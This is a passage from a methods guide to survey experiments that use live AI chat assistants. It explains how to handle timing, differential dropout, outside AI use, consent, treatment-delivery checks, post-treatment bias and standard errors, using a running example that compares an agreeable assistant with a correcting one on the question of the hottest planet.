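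The best remedy is to give all arms the same model, reasoning setting and limit on reply length before the chat starts. The server can then even out the remaining differences in timing. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, it held back each reply until the assigned time had passed and then released the text at 25 tokens per second. But a server can't speed up a reply that is late. Of the 309 people with valid logs, 63 typically waited more than 20% longer than intended, and the researchers excluded them.

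That exclusion rule is risky because the delay occurs after assignment. It allowed 0.4 seconds of slack in the 2-second condition and 4 seconds in the 20-second condition, so it could have removed different kinds of people from each. The running study would do better to hold every reply for, say, four seconds, keep everyone in the main analysis, and report the actual waits in each arm. If the delays still differ a lot between arms, the researcher could randomise the wait length within both arms to test whether it matters.

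### When more people leave one arm

More people can drop out of a demanding chat than an undemanding one, which undoes some of the balance that random assignment created. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI debunking after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, 32 people dropped out of the debunking chat, 3 dropped out of an unrelated chat and none dropped out of an arm that read a list of facts.

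Some people drop out because of what the assistant writes, and others because the software fails. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, 8 of the 26 people who dropped out had never received a first message from the AI. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with an AI, lost about 29% of its participants and attributes this mostly to technical difficulties. It found no significant difference in dropout between conditions, but $p = 0.064$ is weak evidence that the rates were similar. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports the last page each person submitted, which helps readers judge why people left. For example, ten people left after reading a notice about the chatbot and before the chat began.

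Suppose that, in the running example, 460 of the 500 people in the agreeable arm answer the outcome questions, but only 425 of the 500 in the correcting arm do. Suppose also that, among those who answer, average confidence is 64 in the agreeable arm and 60 in the correcting arm. The 4-point difference could be misleading if a particular kind of person tends to quit when corrected.

A method that Lee published in 2009 shows how misleading it could be. It assumes that assignment affects dropout in only one direction, so that everyone who stays with the correcting assistant would also have stayed with the agreeable one. The 425 people who finish in the correcting arm would then have finished in either arm. The 460 in the agreeable arm include similar people, plus some who would have left if the assistant had corrected them. The share of these extra people is

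$$1 - \frac{425/500}{460/500} = 1 - \frac{0.85}{0.92} \approx 0.076$$

This is 7.6% of the 460, or 35 people. Nobody knows which 35 they are, so the researcher considers the two extremes, in which they are the 35 most confident or the 35 least confident people in the agreeable arm. Suppose these groups have average confidence of 98 and 24, respectively.

| People removed from the agreeable arm | Average of the remaining 425 | Difference from the correcting arm |
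|---|---|---|
| The 35 most confident | $(460 \times 64 - 35 \times 98)/425 \approx 61.2$ | 1.2 points |
| The 35 least confident | $(460 \times 64 - 35 \times 24)/425 \approx 67.3$ | 7.3 points |

The effect on people who would finish whichever arm they were assigned to therefore lies between 1.2 and 7.3 points, before allowing for sampling error. Sampling error widens this range by roughly 2.6 points at each end, which takes the lower limit below zero, so the 7-point difference in completion has made a clear result uncertain.

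Costello and colleagues trimmed a similar share, 8.1%, when they compared their debunking chat with the unrelated one. Belief was 9.1 points lower after debunking, with bounds of 7.5 and 12.0 points, and the interval allowing for sampling error excluded zero. In the comparison with the list of facts, they trimmed 10.2% and got bounds of 1.8 and 9.0 points, but the interval allowing for sampling error included zero. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used the same method in two studies where dropout differed by condition, and the AI's advantage remained positive at both bounds.

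The assumption that assignment affects dropout in only one direction may be wrong for a chat. Some people will leave because the assistant contradicts them, but others may leave the arm where it always agrees because they find that tedious. These departures would partly offset each other in the completion rates, so a small difference in completion does not prove that the people who finished are alike in both arms.

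Assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind is simpler, but as Costello and colleagues point out, it does not bound the effect under other assumptions. It also requires a baseline measure of the outcome, so the running study would have to ask about confidence both before and after the chat.

Answers from before the chat can narrow Lee's bounds too, because the researcher can trim separately within groups of similar people. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) could not do this with demographics, because 86 of its 91 dropouts had withdrawn their submission on the recruitment platform Prolific, which then hides their details. If the survey itself asks for demographics before the chat, the researcher still has them for dropouts and can use them if the consent form allows the use of partial answers.

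The effect of assignment includes people who leave the chat early, so researchers need their answers to the outcome questions but not a complete conversation. The chat page can offer a button that ends the conversation and continues the survey, and it can open the next page automatically if the model fails to reply. Researchers can also pay people for answering the outcome questions whether or not they finish the chat.

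If 30 of the 40 people who left the agreeable arm and 60 of the 75 who left the correcting arm answered the questions, the researcher would have outcomes for 490 and 485 people, respectively. The researcher would then trim only 5 people, and the bounds would be about one point apart instead of six.

### Other AIs in the study

Respondents can open another assistant in a second tab. In the running study, someone in the agreeable arm who asks ChatGPT about the hottest planet will probably learn that it is Venus, which is what the correcting assistant tells people in the other arm. Suppose 25% of people with a wrong first answer would revise it in the agreeable arm and 60% in the correcting arm, a difference of 35 points. If 5% of these people in each arm look up the answer and all of them revise, the figures become 28.75% and 62%, and the difference shrinks to about 33 points.

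The arms may also differ in how often people check the assistant's claims with another AI. If 10% of people in the correcting arm do so because the assistant disagreed with them, but only 2% do in the agreeing arm, the difference in outcomes between the arms grows to 37.5 points. Being corrected caused the extra checking, so the effect of that checking belongs in the assignment effect, but it should not be attributed to the assistant's arguments.

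Respondents can also contaminate the data by letting an AI write their messages or answer the questions. Estimates of how often they do this vary widely. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of participants on a large platform reported using language models to answer open-ended questions. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys with 250 people in summer 2025 and suspected AI-written answers from under 10% of respondents on Prolific but over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

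The most direct evidence is more reassuring. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to 712,930 of their submissions on Prolific, up to February 2026. Although 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions. The top 5% of users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true share of assisted submissions may be higher, because the data covered only ChatGPT and most of these people also used other AI services. Sehgal and colleagues also cite evidence that AI agents working without a human make up at most 1% of respondents on most platforms.

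A particular study may have a higher rate of assisted submissions than the 1% average. About half of the assisted submissions involved factual recall, reasoning or similar tasks, as the running study does. About half also involved choices, ratings or exact answers, so checking only open-ended text would miss many cases. Payment decisions did little to discourage the practice, since Prolific users were paid for all 60 submissions in which they had used ChatGPT against explicit instructions and for which a payment decision was recorded.

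Asking people not to use AI is easy and may help. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific users to avoid it and found no suspected use. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use but also led to worse data. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and pasted text, which identified AI use fairly reliably. They also tested AI agents that can operate a browser, and these often identified themselves as AI when asked.

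Researchers should do as much of this screening as possible before assignment. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues had a model flag incoherent or apparently AI-written answers to an open question before the experiment started. Removing people for pasting text during the chat is riskier, because the assistant's behaviour may have prompted them to do it. In the running study, researchers could keep such people in the main analysis and report separately how the result changes without them. They could also ask all participants at the end whether they had looked anything up, and promise that the answer won't affect their pay.

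The chat window is another possible source of contamination. In tools such as Simple Chat and SCALE, it has its own web address, and anyone who copies the address can open the chat outside the survey. A respondent could continue the conversation after answering the outcome questions or start a second one, and a stranger could run up the researcher's bill. Simple Chat can restrict which websites embed the chat, but this does not stop anyone from opening the address directly. It can also restrict access to known IDs and limit the number of conversations and turns, but Bermudez Schettino and colleagues leave these safeguards off by default because suitable limits depend on the study. Researchers should therefore set the limits before launch and afterwards look for conversations that have no matching survey record or that took place outside the respondent's session.

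### Consent, privacy and harmful replies

An ethics committee can approve only the prompts and procedures for a live chat, because it can't read the conversations in advance as it could a vignette. Respondents therefore need to know more about what they are agreeing to. In their sample consent text, Bermudez Schettino and colleagues explain that an AI generates the answers, which may be inaccurate or inappropriate. They also name the company that receives the messages, state how long the company and the research institution may keep them, and ask respondents not to enter identifying details.

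Some people will enter private details anyway. They might mention their workplace or an illness while explaining how they know about planets. Simple Chat stores messages exactly as typed, and copies also reach the model provider, the server's logs and any exported files. Nothing deletes the conversations automatically. Even with random IDs, the text itself can identify someone. The research team should set a deletion date, limit who can read the raw transcripts, and remove identifying details before sharing any. For sensitive topics, Bermudez Schettino and colleagues recommend running an open-weight model on the institution's own computers, so that the messages never reach a commercial provider.

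The team also needs a plan for harmful replies. Simple Chat has no content filter of its own and relies on the provider's. Its developers advise testing the system prompt with hostile messages, reading conversations while the study is running, and giving people support contacts afterwards if the topic is sensitive. In the running example, the agreeable assistant is the greater risk, because it might also agree with a respondent who mentions wanting to hurt themselves or stop taking a medicine. Its prompt should instruct it to agree only about the planet question and to refer anyone in distress to sources of help. Someone on the team should be able to stop the chats whenever the survey is open. Because this assistant endorses wrong answers on purpose, the team should tell all respondents on the last page of the survey that Venus is the hottest planet.

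## Checking that the model delivered the treatment

A researcher who reads the chats to catch harmful replies will also find some in which the assistant did not follow its prompt. In the correcting arm, for example, a respondent may insist on Mercury until the assistant apologises and agrees. The text of a vignette is fixed in advance, so a manipulation check only has to establish how readers understood it. A chat study also has to check whether the assistant's replies followed the prompt.

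### Three questions and three measures

A check on the treatment has to cover three things: whether the assistant did what the arm required, whether the respondent noticed, and whether the perception or belief that the researcher wanted to change did change. A single rating of how far the assistant agreed with the respondent can't distinguish between these. If the average rating hardly differs between arms, the model may not have followed its prompt, respondents may have skimmed the replies, or they may have read a correction and taken it as a friendly aside. Rewriting the prompt would help only in the first case.

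It is better to measure each one separately. Suppose, here and in the rest of this section, that all 1,000 respondents in the running study first answered Mercury, so the correcting assistant always had something to correct. The results might look like this (all figures are hypothetical):

| Question | Measure | Correcting arm | Agreeable arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant say the answer was wrong? | Coding of the transcripts | 93% | 2% |
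| Did the respondent notice? | Share who report that the assistant called their answer wrong | 78% | 6% |
| Did the assistant seem to disagree? | Average rating, from 1 (agreed completely) to 7 (disagreed completely) | 5.1 | 2.2 |

The delivery rate is the share of an arm's conversations in which the model did what the arm required. Here it is 93% in the correcting arm and 98% in the agreeable arm, where the assistant had to avoid calling the answer wrong.

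Coders need a rule for delivery that they would all apply the same way. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited a chat agent for career reflection against its system prompts. One prompt required the agent to get at least 15 responses from the user, which anyone can count. Another required it to "keep the conversation moving", and two readers could easily disagree about whether it had. For the correcting arm, a usable rule is that the assistant says at least once that Mercury is wrong and does not take it back. Without the second condition, a chat would count as delivering the treatment even if the assistant ended by apologizing for the correction. The researcher should write the rule before collecting data, and coders should not know which arm a transcript comes from.

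Participants who never start a conversation have no transcript to code. In the career study, 185 of the 222 participants assigned to the agent began at least one conversation, so at most 83% of those assigned received the treatment, however well the agent behaved.

Factual manipulation checks ask about the content of the experiment, so they show which respondents took it in. *No Harm in Checking* (Kane and Barabas, 2018) distinguishes them from instructional checks, which test whether people read a question closely enough to follow an instruction inside it, and subjective checks, which measure whether the treatment changed the variable the theory is about. If a study finds no effect and few respondents can answer the factual question, inattention is a more likely explanation than a mistaken theory. This is useful to know because survey experiments often find no significant effect of assignment,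 as *More than meets the ITT* (Kane, 2024) points out.

In a vignette study, the correct answer to the factual question is the same for everyone in an arm, but in a chat study it depends on each respondent's transcript. Suppose the question is whether the assistant called the respondent's answer right, wrong or neither. In the correcting arm, 110 of the 500 respondents do not choose "wrong". The assistant never properly corrected 35 people in that arm, and 30 of them are among the 110. Those 30 described their conversations accurately. The other 80 missed or forgot a correction, which is 17% of the 465 people who got one. Scoring by arm would label all 110 inattentive.

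Perception ratings can show that a treatment was only partly delivered even when the transcripts suggest that it worked. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) paired participants with a person or with GPT-5 in a game in which partners exchanged descriptions. One version of the model had extra instructions to write like a human, including keeping its descriptions very short. The transcripts suggest that the instruction about length worked, because messages in these pairs were not significantly longer than in pairs of two people. But only 59% of participants paired with this version thought their partner was human, compared with 84% of those paired with a person and 12% of those paired with the ordinary model. The 59% was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

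What respondents notice can also differ from how they perceive the chatbot. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), an experiment with companion chatbots, therefore asked participants both whether they were aware of their avatar condition and how much the chatbot's language seemed to adapt to theirs. In the running study, a respondent may remember that the assistant called Mercury wrong but rate it as fairly agreeable, perhaps because it disagreed politely.

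### Where to put the questions, and whether to ask them

Asking respondents about the chat can change what they do next. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, argue that a manipulation check is part of what participants experience as well as a measure. In one experiment they describe, sorrow made people less satisfied with their lives, but not if the researchers first asked them how they felt. In other experiments, by contrast, the ease of a memory task affected people's judgements only if they had first rated how easy it was.

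Even a check that asks no questions may interfere with the treatment. Hauser and colleagues describe a dispute over whether people find cartoons funnier when they hold a pen between their teeth, which forces a smile. A large replication did not find the effect, but it had added a video camera to check that participants held the pen correctly. A later experiment found the effect only without a camera, but the difference between the two conditions was not significant, so it is still unclear whether the camera caused the replication to fail.

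In the running study, asking respondents whether the assistant agreed might prompt them to think that agreement isn't evidence. Asking this before the confidence rating could therefore weaken the effect the researcher wants to measure.

Kane and Barabas repeated several published experiments with a factual check just before or just after the outcome question. They found little evidence that asking before the outcome question distorted treatment effects, and no evidence that asking afterwards made people less able to answer the check. They recommend asking immediately after the outcome question, which removes the risk of distortion.

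Hauser and colleagues object that answering the outcome question can influence responses to a check that comes after it. Someone who has just switched their answer from Mercury to Venus may infer that the assistant disagreed with them. This objection is stronger for ratings of feelings and perceptions than for factual questions, whose answers the researcher can compare with the chat transcript. It makes sense to ask for the second answer and the confidence rating first, then the factual question, then the perception rating.

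The researcher could also randomise whether the check comes before or after the outcome, but the running study is too small for this to reveal much. The estimated difference in treatment effect between the two orders has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the study would miss a distortion of 5 points about half the time.

Hauser and colleagues found manipulation checks in 204 of 614 psychology articles, and in 180 of those the check was a verbal question at a fixed point in the procedure. They would keep checks but would prefer researchers to use measures that participants cannot notice, such as coding what people write, or to test the manipulation on other people in a pilot. *The Key Role of Manipulation Checks for Validity Control* is more favourable to checks and argues that they test a premise on which the whole hypothesis test depends.

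Live chat reduces this disagreement because the software saves the transcript anyway, and coding it later cannot affect the respondent. No chat study therefore has a good reason to skip the delivery check. The case against routine checks applies only to questions put to respondents. A study that attributes its results to perceived disagreement needs those questions, but a study of which assistant to deploy could leave them to a pilot, since it makes no claim about what respondents perceived.

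Attention checks belong before the chat, so that the chat cannot influence who is excluded. In a November 2026 experiment reported in *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), participants answered two questions about the task before the first conversation. Those who failed saw the instructions again and had a second attempt, and those who failed twice could not continue.

*Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* recommends a similar approach for vignettes, in which everyone reads a mock vignette and answers questions about it before the real one. The equivalent for a chat would be a short practice exchange on another topic. However, early questions can also affect people, and *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off formally. Hauser and colleagues cite evidence that people who have just passed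 a trick question reason more carefully on the next task. In the running study, such people might be less willing to believe the assistant. The comparison between arms would still be fair, but its result would apply to unusually wary respondents.

### How little a small pilot rules out

Figures on delivery are rare, but the toolkit paper by Banks and colleagues includes some. Its five-minute writing task was an eight-line English poem, and the assistant was supposed to make an obvious mistake by inserting Japanese script into one pair of lines. The assistant failed to keep up this behaviour once in 15 test sessions, run by the research team and outside testers, and 16 times in 218 live sessions.

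Banks and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but it is easy to calculate exact 95% intervals from the counts:

| Sessions | Failures | Observed failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 test sessions | 1 | 6.7% | 0.2% to 31.9% |
| 218 live sessions | 16 | 7.3% | 4.3% to 11.6% |

The pilot's failure rate was very close to the live rate, but partly by luck. Its interval runs from almost zero to nearly a third of conversations. If the true failure rate is 7.3%, about one in three pilots with 15 sessions will find no failures.

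A clean pilot is therefore weak evidence. If an assistant fails with probability $p$ in each session, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ sessions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean pilot leaves reasonably plausible:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 15 sessions, the exact formula gives 18%. The approximation on the right is accurate only for larger pilots. In the running study, an assistant that failed 18% of the time would fail for about 90 of the 500 people in its arm. Ruling out a failure rate above 1.5% takes about 200 sessions without a failure.

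All of this assumes that the pilot tests the same assistant that respondents will use. Banks and colleagues changed both the model and the system prompt during piloting, so some of their 15 pilot sessions may have tested a different assistant from the one in the live study. After any such change, the count of pilot sessions should restart at zero.

### A pilot with difficult users

A program can send scripted messages to the assistant or have a second model play the respondent, which costs less than hiring two hundred human testers. *CogManip* (2026) used the second method to test 13 models for manipulative behaviour. One model played a human user in conversations with each of the 13, and an AI judge scored the conversations.

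The simulated users need to be uncooperative, because colleagues who test a chatbot tend to cooperate with it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots with users who expressed suicidal thoughts and repeatedly refused to be steered towards help. A chatbot's first reply shows little about how it will behave after several refusals. A model coded the replies, and the study left out codes on which the model agreed poorly with a human coder.

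For the running study, the researcher could run 100 conversations with each of three kinds of user in each arm. The failures might look like this (hypothetical figures):

| Simulated user | Failures of the correcting assistant | Failures of the agreeable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Types "Mercury" and moves on | 1 in 100 | 0 in 100 |
| Asks whether the assistant is sure | 2 in 100 | 9 in 100 |
| Insists that the assistant is wrong | 24 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

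The two assistants fail with different participants. The correcting assistant gives in to those who insist, while the agreeable one tells some participants that Mercury is wrong when they ask.

The overall failure rate depends on how common each kind of user is. If 75% of users type "Mercury" and move on, 20% ask and 5% insist, the correcting assistant fails about 2% of the time. If the shares are 55%, 20% and 25%, it fails about 7% of the time. Researchers cannot learn the right mix from simulated users, who may also argue more politely or at greater length than people do. They can run a small pilot with real respondents to estimate the shares and collect some typical messages, then use both in hundreds of simulated chats.

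If the failure rate is too high, the researcher can rewrite the prompt or add a check that runs during the chat. The server in the toolkit by Banks and colleagues can send a reply back to a model for revision before the respondent sees it. In the correcting arm, the server could detect a reply that agrees with the respondent instead of correcting them, and request another. The check becomes part of the conversational policy, so the researcher has to describe it in the paper. Any delay it adds should be the same in both arms.

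### Why failed conversations stay in the analysis

Suppose the correcting assistant still fails to deliver the treatment to 35 of its 500 respondents. Excluding those 35 from the analysis can undo the randomisation, because delivery is a post-treatment variable. The researcher measures it after assignment, and the assignment may have affected it.

A hypothetical case shows how. Suppose being corrected has no effect on whether people revise their answer. In each arm, 100 of the 500 respondents are stubborn and never revise, and the other 400 revise 40% of the time. That makes 160 revisions, or 32%, in both arms. In the correcting arm, 35 of the stubborn people argue with the assistant until it gives in, and the researcher deletes their conversations:

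$$\frac{160}{500} = 32\% \qquad\qquad \frac{160}{500-35} \approx 34.4\%$$

The correcting assistant now appears to raise the revision rate by 2.4 points, although it has no effect. The difference arises only because the researcher removed people who were never going to revise. In a larger sample, with 5,000 people per arm and the same share deleted, the false effect would still be 2.4 points, but the standard error would be only about 0.9, so the result would be statistically significant.

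Deleting people whose chats failed can create a false effect even when both arms have the same failure rate. Suppose the agreeable assistant also fails with 35 people, all of them askers who aren't stubborn. On average 14 of them revise, so deleting them leaves 146 revisions among 465 people, or 31.4%. Both arms have now lost the same number of people, but the false effect grows to 3 points. Deletion would be harmless if failures were unrelated to who was typing, but researchers can rarely establish that from a transcript.

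Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that such errors are common. Of the 75 articles with experiments they reviewed from three leading political science journals, 46.7% controlled for a post-treatment variable or selected people based on one, and about a quarter of the 75 dropped cases based on such a variable. The resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction. Researchers cannot rule it out by testing whether the variable differs between arms, because failing to find a difference does not prove there is none.

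An experiment by Montgomery and colleagues shows how large the distortion can be. They gave online participants a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court, and asked how likely they would be to vote to keep her there. Participants in one arm also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court, which lowered support by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. The researchers then split participants by how close they felt to Eid's politics, which they had asked about after the biography. The endorsement appeared to raise support by 0.26 points among people who felt close to her and to lower it by 0.46 among the rest.

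Neither figure is the effect on a real group of people, because the endorsement made Eid seem more conservative and so different people felt close to her in the two arms. Those who felt close to her in the endorsement arm were considerably more conservative, which accounts for at least part of their greater support.

Dropping people who fail a manipulation check raises the same problem. *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* (2022) describes an experiment in which people read a fictional news story about economic decline or prosperity and then said which it described. Excluding those who answered wrongly produced support for a hypothesis that is probably false.

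A researcher who finds a low delivery rate on the first day can stop the study, fix the prompt and start again with new respondents in both arms, provided they decide this without looking at the outcomes.

### The effect of being corrected

The main result should be the assignment effect, estimated with all failed conversations included. If average confidence is 60 in the correcting arm and 64 in the agreeable arm, assignment to the correcting assistant lowered confidence by 4 points relative to the agreeable one. This is still the right estimate for anyone choosing between the two assistants.

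A researcher interested in correction itself may want to know how much it lowers the confidence of people who receive it. Assignment can serve as an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts the treatment people receive and affects the outcome in no other way. Let $D_i$ be 1 if the assistant corrected respondent $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $Z_i$ be 1 in the correcting arm and 0 in the agreeable one. The estimate divides the assignment effect by the difference in how often the two assistants corrected people:

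$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y_i \mid Z_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}[Y_i \mid Z_i = 0]}{\mathbb{E}[D_i \mid Z_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}[D_i \mid Z_i = 0]} = \frac{-4}{0.93 - 0.02} \approx -4.4$$

To see why this works, divide respondents by what each assistant would do with them.

| Who would correct them | Share of respondents | Contribution to the assignment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correcting assistant | 91% | 0.91 × the effect of correction on them |
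| Neither assistant | 7% | 0 |
| Both assistants | 2% | 0 |

Assignment makes no difference to whether people in the bottom two rows are corrected. If assignment affects confidence only through correction, the whole 4-point fall must come from the other 91%, whose confidence fell by an average of 4.4 points. Montgomery and colleagues call this average effect the complier average causal effect, and Fresh and Shin call it a local average treatment effect. Nobody can tell which respondents belong to the 91%, because each person chatted with only one of the assistants.

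The division increases both the estimate and its uncertainty by a tenth, so it does not make the evidence any stronger. With the standard error of 1.26 from the first section, the 95% interval for the assignment effect runs from 1.5 to 6.5 points. The interval for the effect of correction runs from about 1.7 to 7.1 points, if we ignore the small uncertainty in the delivery rates.

The fixed types of people in the table are a simplification, because the model's replies are random. Let $p_i(z)$ be the probability that respondent $i$ is corrected in arm $z$, and let $\tau_i$ be the effect of correction on that respondent. If the random draw affects the outcome only by deciding whether a correction occurs, the estimate becomes a weighted average:

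$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(p_i(1) - p_i(0))\,\tau_i\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1) - p_i(0)\big]}$$

Respondents get the most weight in the estimate when their chance of being corrected depends most on which arm they are in. In the running study, people who type "Mercury" and move on would get more weight than people who insist on that answer, because the correcting assistant sometimes gives in to people who insist.

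### How a chat can break the assumptions

The exclusion assumption requires assignment to affect the outcome only through correction, the treatment in the denominator. Fresh and Shin consider this especially demanding in conversations, because an arm may change several features of the chat at once. For instance, the correcting assistant may sound more expert, which could lower people's confidence in their own answer whether or not it corrects them. If 1.5 of the 4 points came from that impression, the effect of correction would be $(4-1.5)/0.91$, or about 2.7 points, and the published figure of 4.4 would be about 60% too high.

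High delivery rates do not prevent this error, because the other differences between the assistants also affect people whom the assistant did correct. The shared rules on length, facts and compliments from "Choosing what the chat is compared with" matter more for exclusion than raising delivery from 93% to 99%. If the two assistants still differ in several ways, it is safer to describe the 4.4 points as the combined effect of all those differences on people for whom the chat worked as planned.

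Answers to a manipulation check make a worse denominator than the transcripts. In the table of hypothetical results above, 78% of the correcting arm and 6% of the agreeable arm reported a correction. Dividing the effect of assignment by that difference of 0.72 gives 5.6 points. But a respondent can read that Mercury is wrong, lose some confidence and forget by the end of the survey who said what. Assignment then affects the outcome without changing whether the respondent reports a correction, which violates the exclusion assumption.

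The monotonicity assumption requires assignment to change the treatment in the same direction for everyone it affects. In the running study, anyone the agreeable assistant would correct must also be someone the correcting assistant would correct. Someone who distrusts flattery could violate this assumption by pressing the agreeable assistant until it says that the answer is Venus, but arguing with the correcting assistant until it gives up. Such people are probably rare when the two prompts give opposite instructions about a single fact.

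Tone is much harder to push in the same direction for everyone, as the example of the therapist and the troll suggests. Suppose an uncivil chatbot makes the conversation more hostile than a civil one would for 50% of people, and less hostile for 20%, who work hard to calm it down. Suppose also that a hostile conversation lowers trust in democratic institutions by 4 points in the first group and by 10 in the second. Assignment to the uncivil chatbot then lowers average trust by $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ points through the first group and raises it by $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ points through the second. The instrumental-variable estimate is zero, even though hostility lowers trust in both groups.

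No respondent talks to both assistants, so the main data cannot prove monotonicity. Simulated users can talk to both, so the pilot is a useful test of it. In the hypothetical pilot above, the correcting assistant corrected 99%, 98% and 76% of the three kinds of user, and the agreeable one corrected 0%, 9% and 1%. If the agreeable assistant corrected any kind of user more often than the correcting one did, that would be a warning not to divide at all.

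## Sample size and standard errors when every conversation differs

The confidence intervals for the running study all use a standard error of 1.26 points, which the first section calculated for two fixed texts. The study has 1,000 different conversations, but this variation needs no special correction as long as every respondent gets a fresh conversation. However, 1.26 measures the uncertainty about two particular assistants, and it can be far too small for a claim about agreeable or correcting assistants in general.

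### A fresh conversation for each respondent

Imagine that each respondent could have the chat many times over. Average confidence across those chats would differ from person to person, and each person's confidence would also vary around their own average, depending on what the model happened to write. Say that the differences between people have a variance of 360 in each arm and the variation within a person has a variance of 40 (hypothetical figures). These two variance components add up to 400, the square of the study's standard deviation of 20. The standard error is then

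$$\sqrt{\frac{360+40}{500} + \frac{360+40}{500}} \approx 1.26$$

With one conversation per person, a study can't separate the variance due to the model's random draws (40) from the rest (360). The standard error can be calculated without separating them, because the spread of the 500 ratings in an arm already includes both. Removing the random draws altogether would lower the standard error only to 1.20, about the same improvement as adding 11% more respondents.

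Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, cover the same situation in psychology experiments where each participant responds to one target of their own, such as a friend they have in mind. The ordinary analysis is correct there too, although the units are really participant-target pairs. One arm's conversations may still vary more than the other's, so robust standard errors, which allow the two arms to have different variances, are sensible. Hackenburg and colleagues used them in their persuasion experiments.

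### Texts that many respondents share

A cautious researcher might prefer to have the model write the messages in advance, so that someone can read them all before launch. Say each arm has five messages, each shown to 100 people, and the variance components are the same as before. The 40 now averages out over only five texts instead of 500:

$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{360}{500} + \frac{40}{5}\right)} \approx 4.18$$

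The number of respondents hasn't changed, but the standard error has more than tripled.

The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how alike people are when they share a text. It is the part of the variance that comes from the text, here $40/400 = 0.1$, and it is also the correlation between the answers of two people who read the same message. With $n$ people per text, sharing multiplies the variance of the estimate by the design effect:

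$$1 + (n-1)\rho = 1 + 99 \times 0.1 = 10.9$$

The variance grows by a factor of about 11, so the standard error grows by a factor of 3.3. The 500 people in an arm provide as much information as 46 people who each read a different text.

Didenko and colleagues credit this formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who also studied the same problem in interviewers. An interviewer who sounds impatient or explains a question oddly can push all of her respondents' answers in one direction. Even a small correlation matters when each interviewer does many interviews. If $\rho$ is 0.01, the design effect is about 1.5 with 50 interviews per interviewer and about 6 with 500.

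In these terms, a pre-written message is an interviewer with a workload of 100. A researcher who ignores the fact that respondents share messages, and reports a standard error of 1.26, will find a significant difference in about 55% of studies where the arms do not differ. With only five messages per arm, the 95% margin is about 2.3 times the correct standard error instead of the usual 1.96, so it extends 9.6 points either side of the estimate.

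Different participants can also receive the same reply in their live chats if the temperature is zero, or if the software stores replies to common messages and reuses them. Researchers can check for this by counting identical first replies in the transcripts.

The 4.18 figure is right for a claim about any messages the model might write under these prompts. A campaign that has already printed its ten leaflets and only wants to compare one set of five with the other can use the ordinary formula. Whether a shared stimulus inflates the standard error therefore depends on what the study's claim is meant to generalise to. This matters much more for system prompts than for messages.

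### A single prompt is a sample of one

Each respondent has a different conversation, but all 500 conversations in an arm use the same model and system prompt. If the agreeable prompt happens to be unusually flattering, it affects all 500 conversations and therefore the result.

Psycholinguists faced this problem in the 1970s. A typical experiment compared how fast people responded to two kinds of words, and tested the difference against the variation between participants. That test shows whether new participants would respond in the same way to the same words. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, recount Clark's 1973 objection that words differ from one another, as people do, so the test must allow for both sources of variation. Clark used the term "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" for the mistake of treating the words in an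 experiment as the only words of interest, then drawing conclusions about language. Simulations by Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, showed that a test that allows for only one source of variation can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended.

Social psychologists often make the same mistake when they use people as stimuli. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, discuss studies of whether jurors find child witnesses less credible than adults. Some studies found children less credible, some did not, and some found them more credible. Most had filmed one child and one adult reading a script. When Wells and two colleagues filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within each age group than between them, so the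 earlier studies had mostly measured whether one particular child was more convincing than one particular adult.

The remedy, which Wells and Windschitl call stimulus sampling, is to use several examples of each category. Without it, they argue, the functional sample size is one, however many people take part. In their view, this affects what the experiment measures as well as how far it generalises, because anything peculiar to the one example is confounded with the category, even when the effect is large.

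Researchers easily overlook the problem of using too few stimuli. Wells and Windschitl emailed psychologists a description of an invented study in which a man and a woman asked strangers for directions. Fewer than 15% of the faculty members who replied noticed that one man and one woman were too few. When the description gave the pair's names, Frank and Judy, 63% noticed. Referring to "the agreeable assistant" throughout a paper may hide the same flaw, and printing the prompt itself is a good way to expose it.

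### What one prompt costs in precision

Many different prompts could reasonably count as agreeable, and many others as correcting. Suppose that average confidence varies between the prompts of each kind with a standard deviation of 2 points (a hypothetical figure). With $m$ prompts per arm, the standard error for a claim about the two kinds of assistant is

$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{400}{500} + \frac{2^2}{m}\right)}$$

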